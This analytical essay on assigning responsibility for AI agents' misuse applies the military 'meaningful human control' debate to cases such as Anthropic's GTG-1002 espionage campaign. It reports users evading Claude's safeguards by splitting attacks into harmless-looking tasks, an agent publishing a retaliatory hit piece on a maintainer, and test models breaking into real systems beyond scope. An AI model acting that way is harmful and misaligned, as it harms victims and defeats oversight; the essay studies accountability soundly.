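A requirement to keep a person involved can leave that person to blame without giving them any control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology instead, because the nearest human takes the blame for something they had little power over.

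One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission stressed human failures, though it also described systemic ones. But the operators had not designed the control room, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

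Elish objects that the operators were blamed according to their position in the system rather than their power over it, but does not deny that they made the accident worse. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver, who was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible manslaughter charges. Crootof similarly describes the human rubber stamp as a likely "legal and moral scapegoat".

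This warning against nominal control supports Article 36, which wanted from the start to exclude people who merely press a button. But it also exposes a weakness in the group's list of four elements that are supposed to contribute to control. Accountability is one of them, and Elish's cases show people held accountable without having had much control. An assessor should therefore not treat a person's accountability for an operation as evidence that they directed it.

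The danger is real in civilian cases, because the provider often holds the best records and has an interest in the result. If its agent caused harm, the provider loses an account if the customer is found to have misused the agent, but may lose a product if the agent is found to have acted by itself. A guilty user has the opposite interest and will readily claim to be a crumple zone, blamed for what the system did. But the operators at Three Mile Island were trying to prevent an accident in a plant that other people had built, whereas someone who told an agent to break into a company chose the break-in, even if the agent then did things they never imagined.

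### Command instead of control

A newer group of critics would replace the word "control". Kate Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, points out that some autonomous systems, such as automatic defences against a cyberattack, act too fast for anyone to follow. Others, such as a submarine drone crossing an ocean, are so slow that people can't keep paying attention. Devitt proposes that commanders exercise their judgement beforehand in an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they would refuse if they could no longer decide. The commander would first rehearse with the system in simulations that run at a human pace.

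Devitt acknowledges that medical advance directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because people struggle to foresee the choices that come up. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few authorised actions and will not change its mind. A directive is also invalid if the person signing it had partial or misleading information.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take their model from mission command, the military practice in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to subordinates. They argue that control conflicts with the purpose of autonomy, and that a constant link to an operator gives the enemy something to jam. They also deny that there is an accountability gap, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads up to the use of a system.

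They illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle. A commander orders it to carry a wounded soldier to surgery, picks one of three routes, tells it to favour concealment over speed, and requires it to report, with a recommendation, any deviation that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only detours that keep the vehicle hidden add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to arrive, and takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through and approves.

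Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, the kind a good human subordinate would have shown. One could equally say that the commander's limit failed the first time it mattered. If the vehicle had been a weapon, it might have violated the 2025 Geneva draft's measure against significant changes to the mission without human intervention.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight with a capacity to intervene, which is narrower than Article 36's idea of it as a mechanism for achieving the commander's intent. Their model fits AI agents well. A user's prompt looks much more like an order to a subordinate than like a target profile, and comparing the order with what the agent did is a sensible way to investigate. As a test of direction, however, command is too easy to pass, because somebody always gave the order. If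 a chain of responsibility is always present, every operation has a human director and the investigator has nothing left to determine. The vehicle also chose the detour before the commander approved it, although the commander could have turned it back and so shaped the rest of the journey.

### From a duty to a finding of fact

All of these arguments concern a user who *ought* to have control. This is the main obstacle to applying the standard to misuse, where someone uses an AI agent to commit a crime. A commander does wrong by launching a weapon without adequate control, even if it hits only enemy tanks. A fraudster who uses an agent does wrong by committing fraud. Nobody thinks the fraudster also had a duty to supervise the agent more carefully, and better supervision might only have produced more victims.

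This changes whom a demanding standard of control protects. In war it protects civilians, because fewer weapons pass, but in a misuse case it protects the suspect. If an investigator required ICRAC's full awareness and active deliberation before finding that a person directed an operation, hardly anybody who delegates a long task would count as directing it, and the least attentive user would have the best defence.

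Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) notes that some legal frameworks treat control as a threshold for liability and others as an obligation to prevent harm. It cites both as precedents for regulating weapons, but a threshold can give people a reason to avoid control, while an obligation gives them a reason to keep it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court still declined to treat the contras' abuses as acts of the United States, because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which they happened.

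A user has the same incentive to avoid a finding of control, and can act on it more easily by writing a vague instruction, turning off the approval points, staying away from the keyboard or deleting the logs. Missing records do not prove that the user directed the agent, because somebody with nothing to hide may also keep poor records. But an investigator who treats missing records as proof that the user did not direct it rewards people for destroying them.

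Much of what gave "meaningful" its content also doesn't carry over to AI agents. Of the three purposes that Amoroso and Tamburrini identify, compliance with the laws of war is irrelevant to a fraud, and the argument from dignity is mostly about machines that kill. Only the worry about accountability clearly still applies. Even there, finding the person in control does not settle who is liable. In a footnote, Crootof describes an operator who makes an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon that then does something terrible and unexpected. We can identify who had control, but nobody is guilty under international criminal law because nobody acted wilfully. When someone misuses an AI agent, it may be easy to prove that they meant to do harm but hard to prove that they had control.

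An investigator who borrows the standard's criteria could mistakenly apply its duty to maintain control as well. Take the earlier example of the user who wanted a retailer's customer records, and suppose that the agent also wiped a backup server. A court may well find the user at fault because a reasonable person might have foreseen and prevented the deletion, but that does not show that the user's decisions shaped it. Some parties do owe duties, such as a company that runs an agent on its customers' data, and for them poor control may be a wrong in itself. A finding about whether they directed the operation should not depend on that separate wrong.

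### The criteria as evidence

The four elements that Article 36 proposed are still useful if they aren't treated as obligations, because each describes something an investigator can try to establish about a past operation. The table lists intervention separately because a user may have made the important decisions without being able to stop the agent, or may have been able to stop it without making those decisions.

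| Criterion | What a commander owes | What it can show about a user |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable technology | To use only a weapon whose behaviour they can anticipate | Whether the user could expect this result, for instance from earlier runs |
| Accurate information | To learn about the target and its surroundings before attacking | What the user knew when giving each instruction |
| Timely judgement | To judge each attack while the information is still good | Which choices the user made, and when |
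| Capacity to intervene | To keep a means of stopping a system that runs for long | Whether the user could have stopped the agent but let it continue |
| Accountability | To answer for the attack | Very little about direction |

A commander who fails one of these may have broken a rule, regardless of the others, but a user who fails one has not broken a rule in that sense. A user may have chosen the victim, the goal and the timing while knowing almost nothing about the victim's network. Another may have watched every step on a screen without making any of those choices.

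The same fact can also be evidence both for and against a user's control. If a user switches off every approval point before starting the agent, that decision shapes the operation, since the agent would otherwise have stopped and asked. It is also a reason to doubt that the user made any of the later choices. Many people switch off approvals for honest work because the interruptions are tedious, so the setting alone is weak evidence of why a user did it.

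## What people still did in operations run by AI agents

Whether an investigator can find out which choices a user made depends on what records exist and who holds them. The best public accounts of operations run by AI agents come mostly from Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models. Like any provider, it has an interest in how these cases look, and it decides which ones to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as the most notable it has found and says they "aren't typical misuse". They are good evidence of how much people can hand over to an agent, but poor evidence of how often they do. In several of them, the users got around safeguards that should have made the model refuse.

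### Extortion from a file of instructions

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, to steal organisations' data and demand money for not publishing it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic calls the case GTG-2002. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for a person or group that misuses AI.)

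The user set the aim of making money and wrote a file of standing instructions that Claude Code consulted throughout, covering preferred methods of attack and how to prioritise targets. Who chose the victims is less clear. Claude Code scanned thousands of systems for weaknesses, and Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic, so the choice probably depended heavily on the scan results.

Anthropic also published simulated versions of the agent's session summaries. One lists several companies as abandoned targets and a government financial institution as the main focus. According to another, the user had disabled confirmations (approval points) and wanted the agent to go on to the next victim when it finished. These simulations illustrate the case but are weak evidence about any particular session.

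According to Anthropic, the agent decided how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the threats. It used the victims' financial records to work out ransom demands, mostly between $75,000 and $500,000. It also wrote "profit plans" that listed several ways to make money from each victim, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the data or threatening individuals named in it. Somebody still had to choose among these options, and Anthropic does not say who did.

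Anthropic has described this case in two different ways. In August 2025 it wrote that the AI made "both strategic and tactical decisions". Three months later, when it had a more automated case to compare, it wrote that people had been "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". Both descriptions can be true, because a person can watch and steer a session in which the agent makes most of the choices. But an investigator who quotes only one of them will mislead readers about the case.

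### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

The more automated case was GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

People chose the targets. They also built a software framework that split each attack into tasks, gave the tasks to several copies of Claude Code and kept track of the results. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that goes roughly like this:

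1. A user enters a target and the framework starts.
2. Claude maps the target's systems, finds a weakness, writes code to exploit it and checks that the code works.
3. A user reads the findings and approves the break-in.
4. Claude gets in, collects passwords and other credentials, and works out what each one opens. A user reviews the credentials and authorises access to particularly sensitive systems.
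5. Claude searches databases, extracts the contents and sorts them by intelligence value. A user approves what to take.
6. Claude writes up the whole attack, so that another user can pick it up later.

In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic (2025) estimated that people made "perhaps 4-6" critical decisions per hacking campaign. These decisions were quick. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the user spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours working on a database, and the user spent five to twenty minutes.

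The approvals also came later than you would expect from their names. In the first example, the agent tested its code against the target before it asked for permission to exploit the weakness. In the second, it logged in with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for getting back in and downloaded the results before the user approved the final list of data to take. So a record with an approval at every stage can still include important steps that nobody specifically approved.

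Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop in *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that people did it. Once it was built, a user could enter a target and click a button, but Claude did not move from mapping a target to testing its defences until a person had reviewed the results. Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

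Some of that reviewing was quality control. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, including credentials that did not work, so the users had to check its results whether or not they cared about keeping control.

### Where the 80 to 90% came from

The best-known figure from GTG-1002 is that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic inferred this rather than counting decisions, basing it on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity.

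Anthropic gives two main reasons for thinking the agent worked largely by itself. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. Anthropic first reported this as thousands of requests per second and corrected it the next day. The model also read far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

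The speed of the requests shows that nobody typed each command, but it is much weaker evidence of who made the choices. An ordinary script can also send several requests a second while following a plan that a person wrote in full.

It is also unclear what the figure is a percentage of. The full report attributes 80 to 90% of "tactical work" to the AI and 10 to 20% of "total effort" to people, while the shorter post attributes 80 to 90% of "the campaign" to the AI. In the two timed examples, the user's minutes make up between 1% and 14% of the total. None of these figures clearly includes the time people spent building the framework. Even an exact figure would measure labour, so it would barely reflect a decision such as choosing a victim, which takes very little work.

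Outside critics mostly complained about what Anthropic left out. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that the public still did not know "how often humans had to intervene" or how reliable the AI's output was. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces others can use to look for the same attacker. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with organisations it has information-sharing agreements with.

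Although private sharing may help defenders, it does not address Easterly's point, which matters more for deciding whether a person directed the operation. A list of suspicious server addresses would help confirm that the attacks happened, but it would not show how many times a person stepped in.

Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, also wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. He asked why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get evasions and nonsense. He seems to have read the figure as the AI's success rate, but it is the AI's share of the work. Anthropic reported only a handful of successful break-ins.

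Even the group's aim is somewhat uncertain. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American company's model when that company was likely to detect them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. This is speculation, but an operation's logs may look much the same whether its users wanted to steal secrets or attract publicity.

### From approving steps to editing instructions

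By 2026, some users had become less directly involved in their operations. GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic connects to the group known as Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. The users stole the mailboxes of drone-parts manufacturers and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

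The group had automated much of its routine work. AI workflows registered web domains, sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up access) and watched for anyone who fell for them. Other agents monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware. If a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

Anthropic says the person in GTG-20006's phishing work mainly stepped in to edit "skills", written instructions that tell Claude Code how to do a recurring task. An edit to a skill affects every later run that relies on it, whereas each approval in GTG-1002 covered a single break-in. An investigator who counted approvals in GTG-20006 might find hardly any and miss the edits that shaped the most work.

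Anthropic says that in its 2026 cyber cases in general, people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. But the users of GTG-20006 had AI gather public information and build target lists for phishing, so a person may have chosen a ministry without choosing which of its staff received the emails. Anthropic gives no percentage and no number of decisions for this operation.

Agents did more of the work in other cases too. Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters group, known for data theft and extortion, copied over 2,100 sets of access tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says that AI agents did nearly all of it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an operation, partly run by Chinese undergraduates, in which a lead agent rather than a person divided up the search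 for software flaws among other agents.

In November 2026, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack with no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system Google named "exploit_agent". It monitors security fixes to widely used software, infers the flaw each one corrects, then writes and launches an attack on systems that have that flaw. Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

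"No human in the loop" describes only the intrusion. People set up the system, and a configuration file showed where to enter the access keys for "auto-exploitation". It is unclear whether a person picked French websites or the system found them vulnerable. Google's researchers worked from the attackers' code and server data, and some of the language models ran on the attackers' own machines, where no provider could log their activity.

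### Harm that nobody seems to have ordered

The users in these cases all wanted to break into something, but Scott Shambaugh's case is different. He helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected some code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, and an attack on him of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that a person might have prompted the attack or written instructions to retaliate, or the agent might have come up with it alone. Nobody had claimed the agent at that point, and he could not tell which had happened.

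The user then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's follow-up post, preserved by the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), quotes their explanation. They said they had started the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. They told it to find projects by itself, set its own reminders and blog often about its work. When it reported that somebody had commented on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

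The user said they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent posted it. After the agent told them about the negative feedback, they said only that it "should act more professional". They apologised to Shambaugh, but The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that they never explained why they left the agent running for six days after the post.

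The user's statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" between two denials. The user almost certainly left out the word "not", since the rest of the statement makes little sense otherwise, but no private log is available to confirm this.

The user also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It included the description "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". The agent could edit this file, and the user did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh took the spelling mistakes in some lines as a sign that a person wrote them, which is reasonable but does not show who wrote the other lines.

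Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the user ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. He noted that the agent's rejected code, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the research and writing were too fast for a person. This is strong evidence against a human impostor, but it does little to separate the other two possibilities, because an agent could have worked just as fast after a one-line order. Shambaugh had to rely more on the user's statement, the personality file and the lack of any further attacks to judge between those two. He acknowledged that the user could have sent messages during those 59 hours and might have invented the file.

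The records are much better for a set of accidents at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had set the aim, which was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the company running the test environment.

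No person chose the real victims. One company happened to own a web domain with the same name as the fictional target. Another ran a scanner that automatically installed a malicious software package published by a model. According to its written reasoning, that model believed everything around it was simulated. In the third case, a model could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and found the company that way. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In all four runs of the first incident, the model recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but the attack continued.

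Anthropic was both user and provider here and had complete transcripts, so it could reconstruct all this in detail. But it did not discover the earliest incidents, which dated from April, until it reviewed its records in July. The review followed OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had escaped a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

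### What 832 banned accounts show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a wider sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized what each account did and matched it to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

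Most of these users were still preparing to attack, with 69% using Claude to develop capabilities, nearly always malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though according to the study, better detection may explain part of the increase. The score combines the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm, but it does not measure how many decisions people made. The sample includes only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, so it cannot show how common any practice is among all users who misuse Claude.

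In the study, GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but its 30 techniques looked much like those of dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. It differed because the AI linked the stages of the attack and decided what to do next, which the study's categories could not capture. As of June 2026, ATT&CK had no entries for this kind of autonomous orchestration or for attacks that an AI carries out without human intervention.

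The catalogue's own page on the campaign, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, has the same problem. It breaks the operation down into about two dozen techniques, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and creating a local account. No entry covers letting an AI model run the attack, though one covers obtaining access to a model. The users' approval of the final theft appears only in a note beside the technique for moving data out. An incident report in this format could therefore describe how an attack proceeded without identifying who made the decisions.

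### What the logs leave out

A provider's logs are usually the best place to look for those decisions, since they can contain the user's instructions, the approvals and the time of each. They can also reveal habits. The people behind GTG-1002 mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Other evidence can fill some of the gaps that logs leave:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main limits |
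|---|---|---|
| Instructions and approvals in a provider's logs | What the user asked for and agreed to, and when | Omits conversations between people and anything sent to another provider |
| Timing and volume of requests | Whether a person could have typed each step, and when people were at work | A simple script can be just as fast |
| The agent's actions and written reasoning | The order of events and the grounds the model gave | The stated grounds may not be what produced the action |
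| Standing instructions and personality files | Rules the user wrote or left in place | The agent may have edited them, and a published copy may be false |
| Public activity, such as posts on a code-sharing site | What the agent did in the open, with dates | Omits private messages |
| The attackers' servers and code | How the system worked, even without a provider | Says little about what a person did on a given day |
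| The user's own statement | Aims and reasons that appear in no log | The user has an interest in the outcome |

The name on an account also may not show who is using it. For about three weeks, one of the attackers linked to ShinyHunters used a stolen access key for an AI service to attack other organisations. Billing records would identify the company the key was stolen from, and only the content of the requests would suggest that someone else was using it.

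Some operations also continue where the provider cannot see them. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude in GTG-1002, and it found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams after the first break-ins. MJ Rathbun's user had switched between models from several companies, so none of them had a complete record. Even if the user had sent the message Shambaugh was looking for, an accurate log from any one of those companies might not have contained it.

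## Deciding what counts as one operation and where its limits lie

An assessor who has complete logs still has to decide which events belong to one operation. The invented user who sent an agent after a retailer's customer records chose the retailer and the records, but not the neglected server or the way in. The user therefore directed the theft but not most of the steps in it. Anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by defining the operation more broadly or narrowly, so the assessor should define it before going through the evidence.

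### Why Article 36 asked for control over attacks

Article 36 asked in 2013 for control over *individual attacks* because IHL already requires people to judge attacks one by one. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several explosions and hit several objects, but argues that an attack must have some boundary in space, time or concept, because otherwise people would have nothing definite to judge.

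Armed forces usually divide military action into three levels: tactical (a particular strike or fight), operational (a connected series of them) and strategic (the war as a whole). Article 36 wants people to make the legal judgement at the tactical level. If a general decides only that the expected military gain from a whole offensive justifies the expected civilian deaths, the offensive could still include unlawful strikes that nobody considered separately. People can also estimate the danger to civilians more accurately for a few events in a small area over the next hour than for a month of fighting.

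A weapon that can move from one target to the next makes this arrangement harder to maintain. If it runs for a day after a single decision to launch it, a government may be tempted to call the whole day one attack, and a later weapon may run for a week. Article 36 warns that what counts as an attack could gradually expand from the tactical level towards the strategic one, until a single human judgement covers many separate acts and the government can still claim that a person judged the attack. The group doubts that national weapon reviews would catch this, because they test a new weapon against the law on attacks, and the weapon can change that test by changing what people mean by "an attack".

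This is a prediction, and Article 36 offers no case in which it has already come true. Bode and Watts' work on air defence makes it fairly plausible, because a small role for the operator came to seem normal there without any government announcing that it should. Article 36 also leaves the exact boundary open. In its example of a group of fighting vehicles, one judgement may reasonably cover them all if they are in a limited area that the commander knows about. As the vehicles spread out, the commander understands less about what is around each one, and at some point a single judgement is no longer reasonable. Article 36 concedes that existing law does not settle where that point is.

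### The limits that states listed

States have tried to contain the problem by limiting what a weapon may do after one activation. The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) lists limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. The limit on engagements was later dropped, but it is still useful for AI agents.

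Article 36 explained in 2016 why area and duration matter. A commander can judge an attack only by knowing roughly what the weapon will encounter, and a larger area contains more that the commander does not know about. During a longer run, people and vehicles have time to enter or leave, and the commander's aims may change. So in equally complex settings, more area and more time mean less control, though a large stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a few streets.

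The limits also affect each other. Article 36 pointed out in 2017 that a weapon with a broad target profile may need a smaller area and a shorter operating time than one with a narrow profile. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a bus that stops carrying soldiers before the strike. Delay matters less for a weapon that attacks only warships than for one that might hit such a bus.

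Each of these limits describes how much a single human decision had to cover, though none is numerical. An assessor can also ask how much a single human decision has to cover in an AI agent's operation.

### Campaign, victim and action

An assessor can divide a delegated operation at three levels. The broadest is the campaign, which is everything a user or group does towards one aim. The next is what happens to a single victim, and the narrowest is a single action, such as running a scan or sending a message.

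For GTG-1002, the espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, the answer depends heavily on the level. Anthropic put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". If "campaign" means the attack on one target, people made about 120 to 180 critical decisions. If it means the whole operation, they made four to six in total, and at least 24 of the 30 organisations would have had no decision specific to them. People did choose the targets, but they could have done so in a single decision, by pasting in a list.

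The per-target reading has much better support. "Per hacking campaign" suggests there was more than one campaign. In the full report, Anthropic writes that people "began campaigns by inputting a target", and that Claude kept a separate context "for each active campaign" while it examined several targets at once.

The report's list of decisions also fits. For a single target, people chose it, approved the break-in, authorised the use of stolen credentials, authorised access to particularly sensitive systems, and decided what data to take and what to keep. That makes six decisions, or four or five if some were made together. Six seem too few to cover a handful of successful break-ins. Some ambiguity remains, because Anthropic also calls the whole operation a campaign, even in the sentence that contains the estimate.

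But the range of 120 to 180 is probably too high. Most of the intrusions failed, and people didn't need to decide what to steal from networks the agent never entered. If five of the 30 succeeded, with four to six decisions each, and people made one or two decisions about each of the other 25, the total is between 45 and 80. Five is a guess at what Anthropic means by "a handful", and Anthropic's estimate covers only the decisions it considered critical, so the true total could be some way outside that range. Even so, people probably made at least one decision specific to each target.

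These differences hardly matter at the level of single actions. Even if the thousands of requests at the campaign's peak were only 2,000, and we ignore requests outside the peak, 180 decisions would be fewer than one for every ten requests.

| Level | What people decided in GTG-1002 | Number of human decisions | Did people direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | The aim, the targets and the design of the framework | Unknown | Yes |
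| Single victim | Whether to attack this organisation, break in, use its credentials and take its data | About four to six where the attack succeeded, probably fewer elsewhere | Probably, in each case |
| Single action | Very little, apart from the steps they approved | Far fewer than the number of requests | Mostly no |

Article 36 worried that governments would broaden the unit over which human control is judged. A prosecutor in a misuse case may also want a broad unit, such as a whole campaign, because somebody set the aim of almost every campaign and would then count as having directed everything in it. A suspect has a reason to prefer single commands as the unit, because the agent chose each one.

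Some users already divide their work into small pieces to get past Claude's safeguards. GTG-1002's framework split its attacks into tasks that looked harmless separately. According to Anthropic, a weapons-building cell in Yemen spread its work over several sessions so that no single one revealed its full purpose. An assessor who treated each task or session as one operation could miss the overall purpose, as the model did.

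### Which limits carry over

The type of target is the easiest part of the autonomous weapons standard to apply to AI agents. A user who names one company has decided much more about the victim than a user who asks for any company with weak security. The range of targets may also grow during the operation. In GTG-10007, an operation partly run by Chinese undergraduates, each round of automated scanning expanded the set of targets for the next.

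The number of targets can also be used to judge an AI agent's operation, if the assessor counts how many victims the agent could attack before a person had to make another decision. In a case Anthropic calls GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking user found one way of attacking AI companies and repeated it against roughly thirty of them in about four days, with small adjustments for each. The user kept a separate scope file for each target, which launched the agents' work on it. The user made thirty decisions if all thirty companies had such a file and the user wrote each one, but only one decision if the agents just moved down a list. Anthropic does not specify which happened.

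Duration needs some adjustment as a measure because agents work so fast. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. GTG-10007's agents collected public documents on a schedule, and weeks of that may have involved fewer choices than those three hours did. The assessor should therefore consider both the time since a person last made a decision and how much the agent did in that time. Article 36's reasons for caring about time still apply, since the victim's systems and the user's aims can both change during a long run.

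Geographic limits mostly do not carry over from weapons to AI agents. In war, area is a rough measure of how much the commander does not know, because a larger area usually contains more people and objects. An agent can reach a server on another continent as easily as one next door, so the distance it covered is poor evidence of how much its user understood. Its reach depends on its accounts, passwords and tools, and on any list of systems it is allowed to touch. Attackers linked to ShinyHunters breached one software provider and got data belonging to about 200 of its customers, whose locations made little difference.

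Attackers sometimes choose victims by location. An Iranian user designed web pages to deliver malware only to visitors with Iranian internet addresses. The Russian group behind GTG-20006 tampered with the systems of at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and so reached guests who went online. In both cases, an assessor can record location as part of the target type and drop geographical scope as a separate limit.

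The law leaves a larger gap. In IHL, an "attack" is a unit of conduct that somebody has to judge beforehand. Civilian law divides up conduct in many ways. American prosecutors, for example, can charge each electronic transmission that furthers a fraud as a separate count, or the whole scheme as a conspiracy. But these units help prosecutors decide what to charge. No civilian law seems to name a unit that a person must judge before an AI agent may go on to the next one, so an assessor has to choose a unit and defend the choice.

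### The victim as the working unit

The best working unit is probably the single victim, meaning a person or organisation that the operation targeted or harmed. This includes targets that escaped harm, so the unit does not depend on whether the attack worked. The victim is the nearest civilian equivalent of the specific military objective in international humanitarian law. One unit can still contain thousands of commands, just as one attack can contain several explosions.

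The choice also fits how some users organise their work. GTG-1002's users entered a target to begin an attack, GTG-50020's user kept a scope file for each target, and ShinyHunters-linked attackers stored what they stole separately for each victim. A provider's accounts are a less suitable unit because one account may be used to attack many victims. The records of an attack on one victim could also be spread across several customers' accounts, since a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 rotated between stolen access keys.

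Assessing each victim separately can also reveal differences that a finding about the whole campaign would hide. GTG-10007's agents scanned organisations in many countries, but its users concentrated their hands-on work on victims in China. An assessor might find strong evidence that the users directed the operation against a Chinese company, but much weaker evidence that they directed it against the Southeast Asian government agency whose citizen records it also took. MJ Rathbun's user clearly started the experiment that led to the attack on Scott Shambaugh, but that does not establish whether the user directed the attack.

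Some decisions affect every victim at once, such as building GTG-1002's framework or editing the standing instructions in GTG-20006. These decisions are evidence that a person directed the attack on each victim, though weaker evidence than a decision to attack that victim specifically.

An assessor also needs a rule for how remote a contribution can be and still count as part of the operation. Aurel Sari's article for EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a military weather station that may send data to a missile battery, although the battery can fire without it. Earlier Geneva drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" for components, which on Sari's reading would have excluded the weather station from the weapon. Sari considers the adopted wording, "operating together", much looser, although the Chair said it meant the same thing.

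The stricter test suits an investigator better. One ShinyHunters-linked attacker searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code, and collected stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Most of this attacker's confirmed breaches began with credentials from these two sources. Under the stricter test, the decision to set up that collection counts as part of each of those breaches, but not of any breach that began another way.

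An attack on one victim can also lead to others. If an attacker breaks into an airline's systems and gains access to tens of millions of passenger records, the airline is the victim of the break-in. A passenger becomes a separate victim if somebody then uses their record to defraud them.

### Frauds in which nobody picks the victims

Mass fraud is the hardest test of this proposal because nobody chooses the victims individually. Suppose a user tells an agent to find lonely people over 70, pretend to fall in love with them and ask for money, and 300 of them pay. The user directed all 300 frauds, because the user wanted lonely people over 70 to be defrauded and did not care which ones. A standard that required a decision about each victim would wrongly imply that the user directed none of the frauds.

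The assessor can let one decision cover a group of victims if the group is clearly defined. The assessor can apply the Geneva Chair's distinction, in the United Nations transcript, between a group that people have determined themselves and a class from which the system selects. A fraudster who gives the agent a list of 300 names has determined the group, so the decision covers everyone on the list. A fraudster who asks for lonely people over 70 has only described a class, so the accurate finding is that the user directed a fraud against people of that kind and the agent selected the individuals.

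In a fraud case, this distinction mostly affects how the assessor describes what the user did. It should not excuse the user who gave the vaguer instruction.

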